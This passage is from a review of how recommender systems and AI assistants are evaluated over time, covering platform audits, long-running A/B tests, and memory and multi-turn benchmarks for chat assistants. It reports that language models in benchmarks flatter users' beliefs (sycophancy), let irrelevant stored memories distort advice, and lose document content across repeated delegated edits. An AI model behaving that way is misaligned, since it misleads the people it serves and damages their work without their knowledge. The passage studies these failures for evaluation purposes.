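Sharma and colleagues computed these measures for two research recommenders using about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. With five steps instead of one, users could further raise the probability of a chosen film being recommended to them, and other users could also interfere more. In the simpler recommender, another user's ratings usually had either almost no effect on someone's recommendations or a very large one.

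The researchers could change ratings and recalculate the recommendations, which nobody outside a company can do on its platform. The search for the best reactions also involves 18,530 adjustable numbers, one for each of 3,706 films at each of five steps. On a live platform, an auditor can try only a few strategies, each on new accounts. The best strategy must do at least as well as any that succeeds, so steering experiments like those with AutoLike set a lower limit on what users can reach. A failed attempt is weak evidence that users can't reach a given result, because an untried strategy might work.

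### A real platform with a scripted user

The accounts in these audits do not change as people do. The flat-earth accounts showed the same interest in flat-earth videos on day 15 as on day 1, and they could not get bored, become frightened or delete the app. An audit of this kind therefore measures how the platform adapts to a fixed pattern of behaviour, but not the other half of the closed loop, which is how users change in response to the platform. Gauthier and colleagues had to run an experiment on real people to find out whether X's feed changes anyone's views.

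Keeping behaviour fixed is also the method's main strength. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election. They wrote 14 personas and gave each one to 80 accounts. Within a persona, a language model followed the same instructions for every account, but some accounts appeared to X to have a different age, gender or location. If $\pi$ is the persona and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are two such profiles, the effect of the profile is

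$E[Y \mid s_1, \pi] - E[Y \mid s_0, \pi]$

where $Y$ is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts. With real users this comparison is very difficult, because people of different ages also behave differently. Faults in the language model's imitation matter less too, since they affect both sides of the subtraction.

The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. The profiles made little difference when averaged over all personas. There were about twice as many statistically significant differences within single personas as chance would produce, so roughly half of these differences may be false positives.

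Most audits use far fewer accounts. If four accounts show no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. That figure applies only to accounts with the same script, because the scripts are not a random sample of real users' behaviour. The accounts are also new, and a platform may explore more with new users or treat suspected bots differently.

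Changes to the platform during the run are harder to deal with. Accounts that run at the same time are subject to the same changes, so comparisons between them remain fair. But drift is a change within an account over time, and an algorithm update or a week of dramatic news can look like adaptation to the user. In the TikTok audit, the number of political videos jumped at the same times for right-leaning and left-leaning accounts, which suggests a common cause. Auditors could separate the two explanations by starting accounts on different dates, then comparing a new account with one in its second week on the same version of the platform.

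### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, the auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the platform must publish the report.

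*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four audit reports from the first round, published in 2024. The auditors were accountancy firms and relied on financial auditing methods, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and observing a procedure at one moment. To test compliance with the rule that users must be able to change how a recommender works, YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram checked that the option existed and was easy to find.

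TikTok's auditors tried to assess the whole audit period but reported that they could not, because they did not have enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender. Solarova and colleagues observe that the auditors who acknowledged this difficulty were the ones who gave a negative conclusion, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones.

The law requires auditors to examine how platforms manage risks to minors and to users' well-being, many of which develop over time. The evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but no particular test is prescribed, so auditors can study changes over time. These first audits, however, mostly checked single moments. Solarova and colleagues propose adding sockpuppet audits, for example 20 days of use by accounts that differ only in whether the user is a minor.

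In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), the same institute later audited how TikTok targets advertising at minors. The commercial content shown to minors' accounts, including promotional videos that creators had not labelled as advertising, matched their interests five to eight times as strongly as formal advertising matched those of adults. The Act's ban on profiling minors covers only formal advertising, so an official auditor could find full compliance even if a teenager's feed were full of personalised promotions.

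## Randomised experiments on real users, short and long

An A/B test randomly assigns real users to one of two versions of a recommender. Unlike sockpuppet accounts, these users can get bored or change their minds. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions is the likely cause. Both the users and the recommender in the closed loop are real, but it is harder to tell from a few weeks of data what will happen over the following years.

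Sigerson and colleagues asked the 26 experts at their one-day workshop this question. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment ends within three months, but companies set their goals by the quarter or the year. The workshop's standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users after six months.

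### When two weeks are enough

Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction. The best evidence comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms to estimate each test's effect over 63 days. The estimate and the actual 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no clear difference) about 95% of the time.

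Most of this agreement is about changes that did very little. Some 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear difference, so someone who always predicted "no clear difference" would have been right about four times in five. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days behind the estimate. (The published figures cannot all be exact. The paper puts the share of 14-day estimates with no clear difference at 86.5%, which implies disagreement in at least 7.5% of cases.)

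Of the versions that looked better after 14 days, 79% were also clearly better over 63 days, and none were clearly worse. However, only 65% of the versions that were clearly better over 63 days had looked better after 14 days.

A company can reasonably accept these misses, because it would need about 1.5 times as many tests ($1/0.65$) to find as many improvements as before, and the shorter schedule allows up to four times as many. This argument does not apply to detecting harm, because running more tests of other features will not reveal a harm that one test ended too early to detect.

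Microsoft also reported that it found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop a test when the early results are very good or very bad, and long tests are expensive, so companies reserve them for major changes.

### Effects that reverse or keep growing

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, including weaker protection against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others after a month, but were less active overall after two years. YouTube made the opposite change, ranking tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a group without the change.

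Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, trace these results to an internal Facebook document and two books, and give no margins of error. But other companies have reported similar patterns. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually came back less often. When Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications, time spent on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

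In each case, an immediate response and a slower one pull in opposite directions. A misleading headline wins a click today but makes the reader trust the app less. The total effect after time $t$ might be

$a + b\,(1 - 2^{-t/h})$

where $a$ is the immediate effect, $b$ is the eventual size of the slow one, and $h$ is the time the slow effect takes to reach half that size. Suppose a change raises use by 0.5% immediately but eventually costs 1%, with a half-life of 12 months. The total is +0.44% after one month, zero after a year and −0.25% after two years. These numbers are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the Facebook result.

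More often, an effect keeps the same direction over time but changes in size. A 21-month experiment at the radio service Pandora varied how much advertising listeners heard, and effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Effects can also shrink as novelty wears off. A badge that Pinterest added raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

Workshop participants said that ranking changes on social media can take about a month to reach half their eventual effect on daily users. If there is no immediate effect, the formula above implies that a one-week test would measure 15% of the eventual effect and a three-month test 88%. Detecting an effect 15% as large takes about 45 times as many users. A short test can therefore miss a harm even if the effect never changes direction.

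Short tests are most reliable when a change helps or annoys people immediately and keeps doing so, such as making a film easier to find. They are least reliable when a change increases activity now but reduces trust later. Participants said results were most likely to reverse for changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some price tests. Many worries about feeds involve changes that raise activity at the expense of later trust, so the generally good record of short tests is only partly reassuring.

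### Predicting the long run from surrogates

A *surrogate* is a short-term measurement that stands in for a long-term effect, much as doctors may judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Zhang and colleagues used the first 14 days of the outcome itself. They predicted each user's 63-day average as

$\hat{\mu}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i1} + \dots + \beta_{14} Y_{i14}$

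where $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for user $i$ on day $t$. They learned the weights $\beta$ from the same users' earlier records or from a similar test. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for users with the new version minus the average for the control group.

Such predictions depend on strong assumptions. Suppose that in the news app's records, people who open one more story a day keep the app two months longer. The company tries more sensational headlines, readers open one more story a day, and the surrogate predicts two extra months. But the heavy readers in the records may have stayed because they had more free time, not because they opened more stories. The headlines may also damage trust without reducing clicks, so clicks would not reflect the whole long-term effect. And a click on a sensational headline may be a weaker sign of loyalty than the clicks in the old records.

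Researchers compared several methods based on ordinary user records with the results of Pandora's long experiment and found that the methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. A surrogate can also stop working once a team tries to improve it directly. For example, activity on day 7 may predict activity on day 60 until the team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days.

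A permanent change to an adaptive system keeps affecting users after the test ends, and the system keeps learning from them, so measurements from the first two weeks may not show how the feed affects a reader on day 100.

Companies can instead learn from past experiments which short-term effects tend to precede which long-term ones. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to justify a new surrogate, which it has since calculated for 257 tests. But if chance puts a few more heavy viewers in one group of a test, both short-term and long-term viewing will be higher there. Across many tests, the two measures will then appear linked even if none of the changes had any effect. One solution is to split the users in each test at random, then measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other.

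Few platforms have enough long experiments to learn a surrogate this way. Participants found that it was often hard to find a better surrogate than the short-term version of the outcome itself, and agreed that any surrogate needs checking against at least some long experiments.

Spotify made such a check after using a surrogate to choose podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes a system that scores each show by multiplying the chance that a user tries it by one plus the number of days she is then likely to return to it over about two months. A show that 10% of users try and then return to on two days scores $0.10 \times 3 = 0.3$. One that only 6% try but return to on nine days scores $0.06 \times 10 = 0.6$, so it ranks higher. The method assumes that how a user discovered a show does not affect how often she returns. In an A/B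 test with 60 days of data, the system increased listening time from recommendations by 81% for the affected users, compared with a system that maximised the chance of a first listen.

### How arrivals and departures distort a test

Even a perfectly measured effect on today's users can differ from the effect on future users. Suppose 100 loyal and 100 casual readers join the news app every month. Each month, 10% of the loyal readers and 50% of the casual ones leave for good. The numbers settle when departures equal arrivals, at $100/0.10 = 1{,}000$ loyal readers and $100/0.50 = 200$ casual ones.

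A new version makes the app more appealing to casual readers and slightly worse for loyal ones, so the monthly departure rates become 35% and 12%. In a one-month test on the existing mix of readers, total departures fall from 200 to 190 per 1,200 readers. The company launches the new version for everyone:

| Months after launch | Loyal readers | Casual readers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
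| 1 | 980 | 230 | 1,210 |
| 3 | 947 | 262 | 1,209 |
| 5 | 921 | 276 | 1,197 |
| 24 | 841 | 286 | 1,127 |
| Long run | 833 | 286 | 1,119 |

The gain among casual readers appears early because they come and go quickly, but the loss among loyal readers takes years to build up because each one who leaves early would probably have stayed for a long time.

Ma (2024) proves in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* that a change can improve both common measures of success in a test and still lead to lower quality and fewer users in the long run. In one example, average recommendation quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 during the test, and the share of users leaving falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. In the long run, quality settles at 0.611 and the number of users is 3.5% lower than before the change. The result is theoretical, and nobody knows how often real tests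 meet its conditions, but a company can look for them by measuring departures separately for long-standing and recent users.

Averages over the users who remain can also mislead. If 100 users click on ten advertisements each, the total is 1,000 clicks. If a change drives away 20 of them and the other 80 click on 11 each, clicks per active user rise by 10% but total clicks fall to 880.

*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem for a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams, by adding artificial effects to real click records. Ordinary analysis of the first week found a gain of 0.32 in clicks per active user, and the estimated long-run effect was close to zero. But when the researchers counted users who had left as making no clicks, total clicks over a user's remaining time on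 the service fell by 0.70.

Short tests also miss people who rarely visit. Someone with a one-in-30 chance of opening the app on any given day has only a 21% chance of appearing in a seven-day test. Sigerson and colleagues call this *activity bias*. These infrequent users may respond quite differently from daily users.

### A campaign that retrained the recommender

The celebrity sleep reminders that increased late-night viewing show how the effects of a temporary change can continue after it ends. The platform, which has over 400 million daily users, ran the campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, and Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group. The platform boosted the reminders' ranking only until a user had received one, so each user got at most one boosted video. The average user receives about 400 videos a day.

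Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder video, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The 14.75% rise in late-night use is an average over everyone in the campaign group. If the whole rise came from the 16.2% who received a video because of the campaign, their late-night use went up by about 93%. This is a surprisingly large effect for one video that was generally under 30 seconds long.

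Late-night use was still 6.9% above the control group's in the week after the campaign and 3.6% above it in the eighth week. Total use stayed just under 1% higher for six weeks, and then the difference was no longer statistically clear. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the two groups behaved alike, as expected.

The evidence that the recommender had learned something comes mainly from changes in the feed. Over the following eight weeks, gaming videos took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while books and cars took up smaller shares. Subjects generally gained more if celebrity fans had often received them before the campaign. Users also became more likely to watch what they were shown, but this increase did not clearly follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues argue that it would have if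 the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

This makes retraining a plausible explanation, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games. Luo and colleagues report that the recommender increased celebrity content most for users who had previously received a moderate amount, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. People who stay up later may also watch more games at that hour, which would change the feed's mix without the recommender learning anything about celebrities. The experiment could have settled the question by including a third group that received the reminders but whose reactions the platform excluded from training.

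Temporary changes do not always have lasting effects. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a Spotify experiment on podcast recommendations that had large effects on which podcasts people followed. Those effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared.

### When the two groups share training data

An A/B test is meant to compare what would happen if everybody had the new version with what would happen if nobody did. But both versions of a recommender usually learn from the same pool of clicks, so each group's behaviour can alter the other's feed. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

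They found signs of it in an experiment that assigned whole countries to either the old or the new version of the algorithm. The new version promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the old version, people engaged more with this content in those whose viewing had previously overlapped more with viewing in the new-version countries. The old algorithm had apparently learned from clicks in the new-version countries.

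Sharing data can even make the worse version win. Suppose readers click on 50% of crime stories and 60% of cycling stories, but the news app starts out believing that crime is more popular. Version A always shows the topic that looks best. Version B does the same 90% of the time and shows the other topic in the remaining 10%. The table gives their click-through rates once the app has had time to learn:

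| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Each version learns only from its own users | 50% | 59% |
| Both versions learn from all users | 60% | 59% |

On its own, Version A never tries cycling. In the test, it benefits from Version B's exploration without exploring itself, and finishes one point ahead. If the company gives Version A to everyone from the start, nobody discovers that readers prefer cycling, and the click-through rate stays at 50%.

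Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove a general form of this result for simple learning algorithms. Sharing data can reverse the comparison when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it explores too much. As a check, they suggest giving the apparent winner to a growing share of users, which fits how companies already release software. If overall performance falls as that share rises, the apparent winner may have been relying on the other version's exploration.

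Separating the data removes the interference, but each version then has less to learn from, which may hurt one more than the other. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a related error that can become permanent when training uses a common log. Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users to one version keeps more of the data together, but some data still crosses between groups. A company can also switch everyone back and forth between the versions, but users may then still be reacting to the version from the previous period.

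In the sleep-reminder experiment, shared training would probably have moved the control group's feeds in the same direction as the campaign group's, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds.

### Business measures, hidden groups and short horizons

Nearly all the outcomes in these experiments are business measures, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. A count of return visits does not show whether users come back because the service is useful or because they find it hard to stop. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being.

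Some platforms do survey their users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but they seldom change satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. They may still have smaller effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a test needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group. Detecting the shift of 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found on X would take about 1,100 survey responses per group, and detecting a shift of 0.01 would take 160,000. On a platform with a billion users, even an average shift that small could matter.

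An average can also rise when a change harms some users. If use rises by 1% among 95% of users and falls by 15% among the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.2%. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method for finding groups in which a surrogate fails. But a tester who checks 20 groups at the 5% level can expect one false alarm even if the change had no effect. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the reminders seem to have reduced late-night use by about 2% among the people who needed them least, those who had not used the app at night in the previous week, but this could be due to chance.

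Two months is also a short time to judge a change in someone's habits or opinions. Twitter ran a longer experiment. It began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 analysis found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. However, Sigerson and colleagues point out that the product keeps changing during a long experiment, and so does an algorithm that learns from its users. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of several versions.

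Ethics also limits what these experiments can measure. A company that sees early signs of serious harm should stop the test, so it will never learn how large the harm would have become.

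## Tests of chat assistants across many turns and sessions

A news app learns mostly from clicks and can only choose among existing stories. A chat assistant writes its own replies, and its users tell it what they want, why they want it and what they fear. According to Li and colleagues, the assistant can therefore ask questions to draw out more information, and if a user explains why she rejected a suggestion, its next reply can address her exact objection. They add that the same assistant may also advise her on work, relationships and shopping, so an inference from one area can affect its advice in another. They hypothesise that these features could make the feedback loop tighter than a news app's, but they do not present this as a measured difference.

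An assistant's memory can also carry a mistake into later conversations. Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to help her brother stop gambling, and it wrongly stores the note "user has a gambling problem". Three months later she asks how to invest her savings, and it steers her away from shares because of her supposed addiction. The woman may not know the note exists, and a reviewer who read only the second conversation would find nothing wrong with the cautious advice.

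### Fixed and reactive histories

Testers need a conversation history to test an assistant with memory. They can write a *fixed history* in advance and give every assistant the same one, or they can use a *reactive history*, in which each new message depends on what the assistant has just said.

Fixed histories are easy to reuse and make comparisons between assistants fair. But the assistant's replies don't affect what comes next, so fixed histories do not test the closed loop. A fixed history could show what an assistant does with the false note about gambling, but it would take a history that changes in response to the assistant to show whether the woman would object to the odd advice and whether the assistant would then correct the note. Most recent benchmarks use fixed histories, at least in part.

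### Memories that leak or flatter

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 500 cases. Each case gives the model a fixed list of stored facts about a user, followed by a single question. The lists average about ten facts. In 200 cases, the list includes facts from another part of the user's life that the answer does not need, and the model fails if they distort its reply, an error called *cross-domain leakage*. Another 200 cases test for *sycophancy*, or unwarranted agreement. In these, the list includes the user's beliefs or self-image, the question calls for an objective answer, and the model fails if it tells her what she wants to hear. The last 100 cases check that the model uses its memory when it should.

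In one case of leakage, a user is worried because a close friend has become distant and asked for "some space to figure things out". The stored facts include the user's break-up with a partner who had used the same words. Models treated the friend's request as being as final as the break-up.

The median failure rate across the models was 53% for leakage and 98% for sycophancy. These figures are high partly because the test cases came from an automated search for combinations of facts and questions that made models fail, so the rates describe hard cases and not everyday use. Each model also had three tries at each case, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. On the first try alone, the medians were about 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy. The language model that judged the answers was also somewhat too strict about leakage. In a check of 52 answers, a human agreed with only 68%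 of the failures it had flagged.

Memory still accounts for much of the sycophancy. When the researchers gave five of the models the same questions without any stored facts, the average failure rate was about 30%. The true rate may be lower, because the judge still saw the stored facts and could mistake a coincidental match with them for flattery.

One remedy is to show the model only memories that are close in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting tested, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use helpful memories properly in 97% of cases, up from 20%. A tester who measured only leakage and sycophancy would have recommended this setting.

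### Any failed turn or only the last

Pulipaka and colleagues also put 150 of their questions at the end of short conversations, in which another language model played the user and spoke three to five times. The simulated user led up to the final question in some conversations and began with an unrelated subject in others. This is closer to real use, but the stored facts and the substance of the final question were still fixed in advance.

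The researchers scored these conversations in two ways. One score is the share of conversations in which the last reply fails, and the other is the share in which at least one reply fails. The difference grows with length. If an assistant has an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn, the last-turn score is 2% however long the conversation is. The any-turn score after $k$ turns is

$1 - 0.98^k$

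which is about 10% after five turns and 64% after fifty.

The right score depends on the harm. The any-turn score suits dangerous medical advice, because one piece of it may be enough to injure someone even if the assistant gives a sound answer later. A flattering remark that the assistant soon corrects may do little damage. Neither score shows whether an assistant gets worse as the conversation continues. Measuring that requires the failure rate at each turn.

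For leakage and sycophancy, the any-turn scores were often close to the rates from three tries at a single question. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, leakage was 64% in three tries, 66% in conversations that led up to the question and 70% in those that changed subject. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the single-question test is a substitute for testing whole conversations that takes fewer resources. That may hold for these short conversations, because three to five replies give a model about as many chances to fail as three tries do, but it is much less likely to hold for fifty turns.

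GPT-5.2 failed to use helpful memories properly in 26% of cases when the question was asked on its own, and in 46% when a related conversation came first. The researchers suggest that the model relied on what the user had just said and made too little use of its stored memories.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Later that year, Anthropic described a test in which its models take over partway through real past conversations about suicide or self-harm. The test shows whether a model can change course after a conversation has gone badly. Because another model wrote the earlier replies, it does not show how often the conversation would have gone badly with the new model from the start.

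### Memories that are no longer true

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests whether assistants keep up as people move house, change jobs and go off their favourite films. It contains simulated conversations for ten invented people over a week, a month or three months. In the three-month conversations, each person adds, changes or deletes a piece of information roughly 1,170 times, and more than a third of these are changes or deletions. The assistant then has to recall facts, draw conclusions from them or make recommendations.

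Many memory tests check only whether the answer contains the right information. Memora also subtracts points for using information that is out of date. If $P$ is the share of current facts that the answer includes and $F$ is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, the score is

$\max\left(0,\ P - \lambda(1 - F)\right)$

where $\lambda$ is the number of outdated facts on the checklist divided by the total number of facts on it. For example, a user who has grown tired of Christopher Nolan's films asks what to watch. Her checklist has three current preferences and one outdated one. An answer that reflects all three current preferences but also suggests a Nolan film scores $1 - \frac{1}{4} \times 1 = 0.75$. An assistant can therefore get a fairly good score while still annoying its user.

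Uddin and colleagues tested four language models that read as much of the history as they could take in, and six *memory agents*, which save facts in a separate store and look them up. All of them did worse at recalling facts over three months than over a week. The score of one agent, MemoBase, fell from 44 to 15 out of 100.

The average penalty for outdated facts, out of a possible 300 points across the three tasks, rose for the memory agents from 18 over a week to 30 over a quarter. For the language models without extra reasoning, it fell from 33 to 18 because the longer histories no longer fitted into their input, so they lost current facts along with outdated ones.

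The penalty can also change which system scores highest. Over a month, the agents MemoryOS and A-Mem scored 113 and 112 before the penalty, ahead of Nemori at 105. After the penalty, Nemori led with 90, and the other two had 84 and 83.

Memora's histories are fixed, and other language models wrote both sides of the conversations, so the simulated users never get to correct the assistant being tested. Uddin and colleagues argue that real users may be harder for an assistant to follow because they contradict themselves and mention changes only indirectly. But real users can also say "I told you I moved", which makes the task easier. The simulated users also have about 22 separate conversations a day. An ordinary user might take a year or more to produce as much history as Memora includes for one month.

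### Twenty edits to one document

A user can also ask an assistant for a series of edits to one document. Each edit starts from the result of the last, so earlier mistakes carry over. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how quickly these mistakes build up. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation.

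Checking long sequences of edits by hand would be expensive, so the researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final file matches the original. A program for each field compares the contents of the two files and ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g. Ten pairs make a run of 20 edits.

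The instructions are fixed, but the document depends on what the model did before. The test therefore covers how the model repeatedly works on its own output, with no user involved. A real user might notice that half the accounts had disappeared and stop, or might not check until the end of the year.

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The order of the models after two edits was broadly similar to the order after 20, but there were large exceptions. The table shows what would remain if each model kept losing content at its initial rate, compared with the actual result:

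| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Expected after 20 edits at the same rate | Actual result after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

Simple extrapolation underestimated all four models, but by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

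The losses slow down partly because they are uneven. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score in one pair of edits. By the end, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had had at least one such failure. Some documents probably break early while others survive almost any number of edits, so an average of 71.5% describes few individual documents well. But losses had not stopped after 100 edits, when GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7%.

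Short tests also understated how much irrelevant files lowered scores. Removing these files from GPT 5.4's input raised its score by 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20. A company that tested only two edits might reasonably decide that removing them was not worth the effort.

Current models may well do much better than those in the study, the newest of which date from March 2026. OpenAI's best score had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before that. Laban and colleagues gave the models that could run code only basic tools, and those models did slightly worse than models that simply rewrote the text. A better-designed editing program could change that result.

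### Experiments that last for weeks

None of these benchmarks includes a real user, and Li and colleagues warn that simulated distress or dependence is not evidence of harm to people. Not every change is harmful, either. They cite research in which AI companions temporarily eased people's loneliness. Several recent experiments have therefore followed people over weeks and measured particular outcomes.

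In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly chose whether the assistant could see a person's earlier conversations.

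In a randomised test with real users, access to past conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant. Such tests of memory are rare, but this one covered only a month of short conversations with an older model, Llama 3.1. Memory may matter more when an assistant has years of information about someone or can act on what it has stored.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A company that chose between the versions after one session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm ones a month later.

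Meanwhile, people reported more sadness at the end of their conversations as the weeks passed, especially with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as growing attachment. However, most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the assistant, so the end of the experiment may have caused part of it. Attachment is also not harmful in itself. The researchers found no clear benefit to mental or social health after four weeks.

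*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day for three weeks with an assistant that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged their views, and the rest had no assistant. People whose assistant agreed with them ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

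The assistants in this experiment kept no memory between conversations, so any change that built up over the three weeks must have been in the users. The experiment therefore tests only the user's side of the feedback loop between user and assistant. People felt increasingly understood by both the agreeable and the neutral assistants, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiment this feeling declined over the month. The studies used different models, questions and schedules, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

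Experiments that give people an assistant cannot easily reproduce years of reliance on one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. They also installed software that blocked more than thirty services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

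Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had their accounts longer, but did not vary with how much time they spent on AI each day. This fits the idea that reliance builds slowly, although people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways. General well-being did not clearly change.

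Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey but only 66% of the one-day group did. If lonelier people in one group were more likely to drop out, the comparison would be distorted. Participants also knew which group they were in. They had all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users might have refused.

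Removing an assistant may not reverse the effect of introducing one. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one did not reverse the change in their views. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested the introduction of a chatbot and found that people who talked to it for three weeks were no more or less lonely than people who played word games.

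Longer studies usually have to give up random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It reports that continued companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for the missing answers depends on assumptions about why people did not reply. The link may also arise because unhappy people who are already withdrawing from others turn to a companion.

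Li and colleagues describe a four-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on any outcome. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomly assigned how much people used it, so these people's troubles may have come before their heavier use.

### Forecasting how an assistant will change

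Experiments with people are too slow to repeat for every new version of an assistant, and no test before release can cover every user's memories. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose learning to predict how an assistant will change, using the trajectory elicitation sandboxes and predictive monitors introduced earlier. One of their examples is a medical assistant that learns from empathetic conversations and gradually gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

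Testers would start many copies of this assistant and put each through a long series of sessions. The messages could come from a script, from simulated patients who react to the replies, or from the assistant itself if it can choose what to do next. A script lets testers try particular conditions, including attacks. With the other two options, the assistant's output affects its later input, although simulated patients add their own errors to the results.

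After every 20 sessions, for example, the testers would switch off learning and ask each copy the same questions about privacy. If learning stayed on, the assistant could learn from the test, which would make the next measurement wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the resulting description of a copy's abilities and tendencies its *behavioural profile*. Assistants with very different memories may have similar profiles, so a profile is much easier to track than an assistant's complete state.

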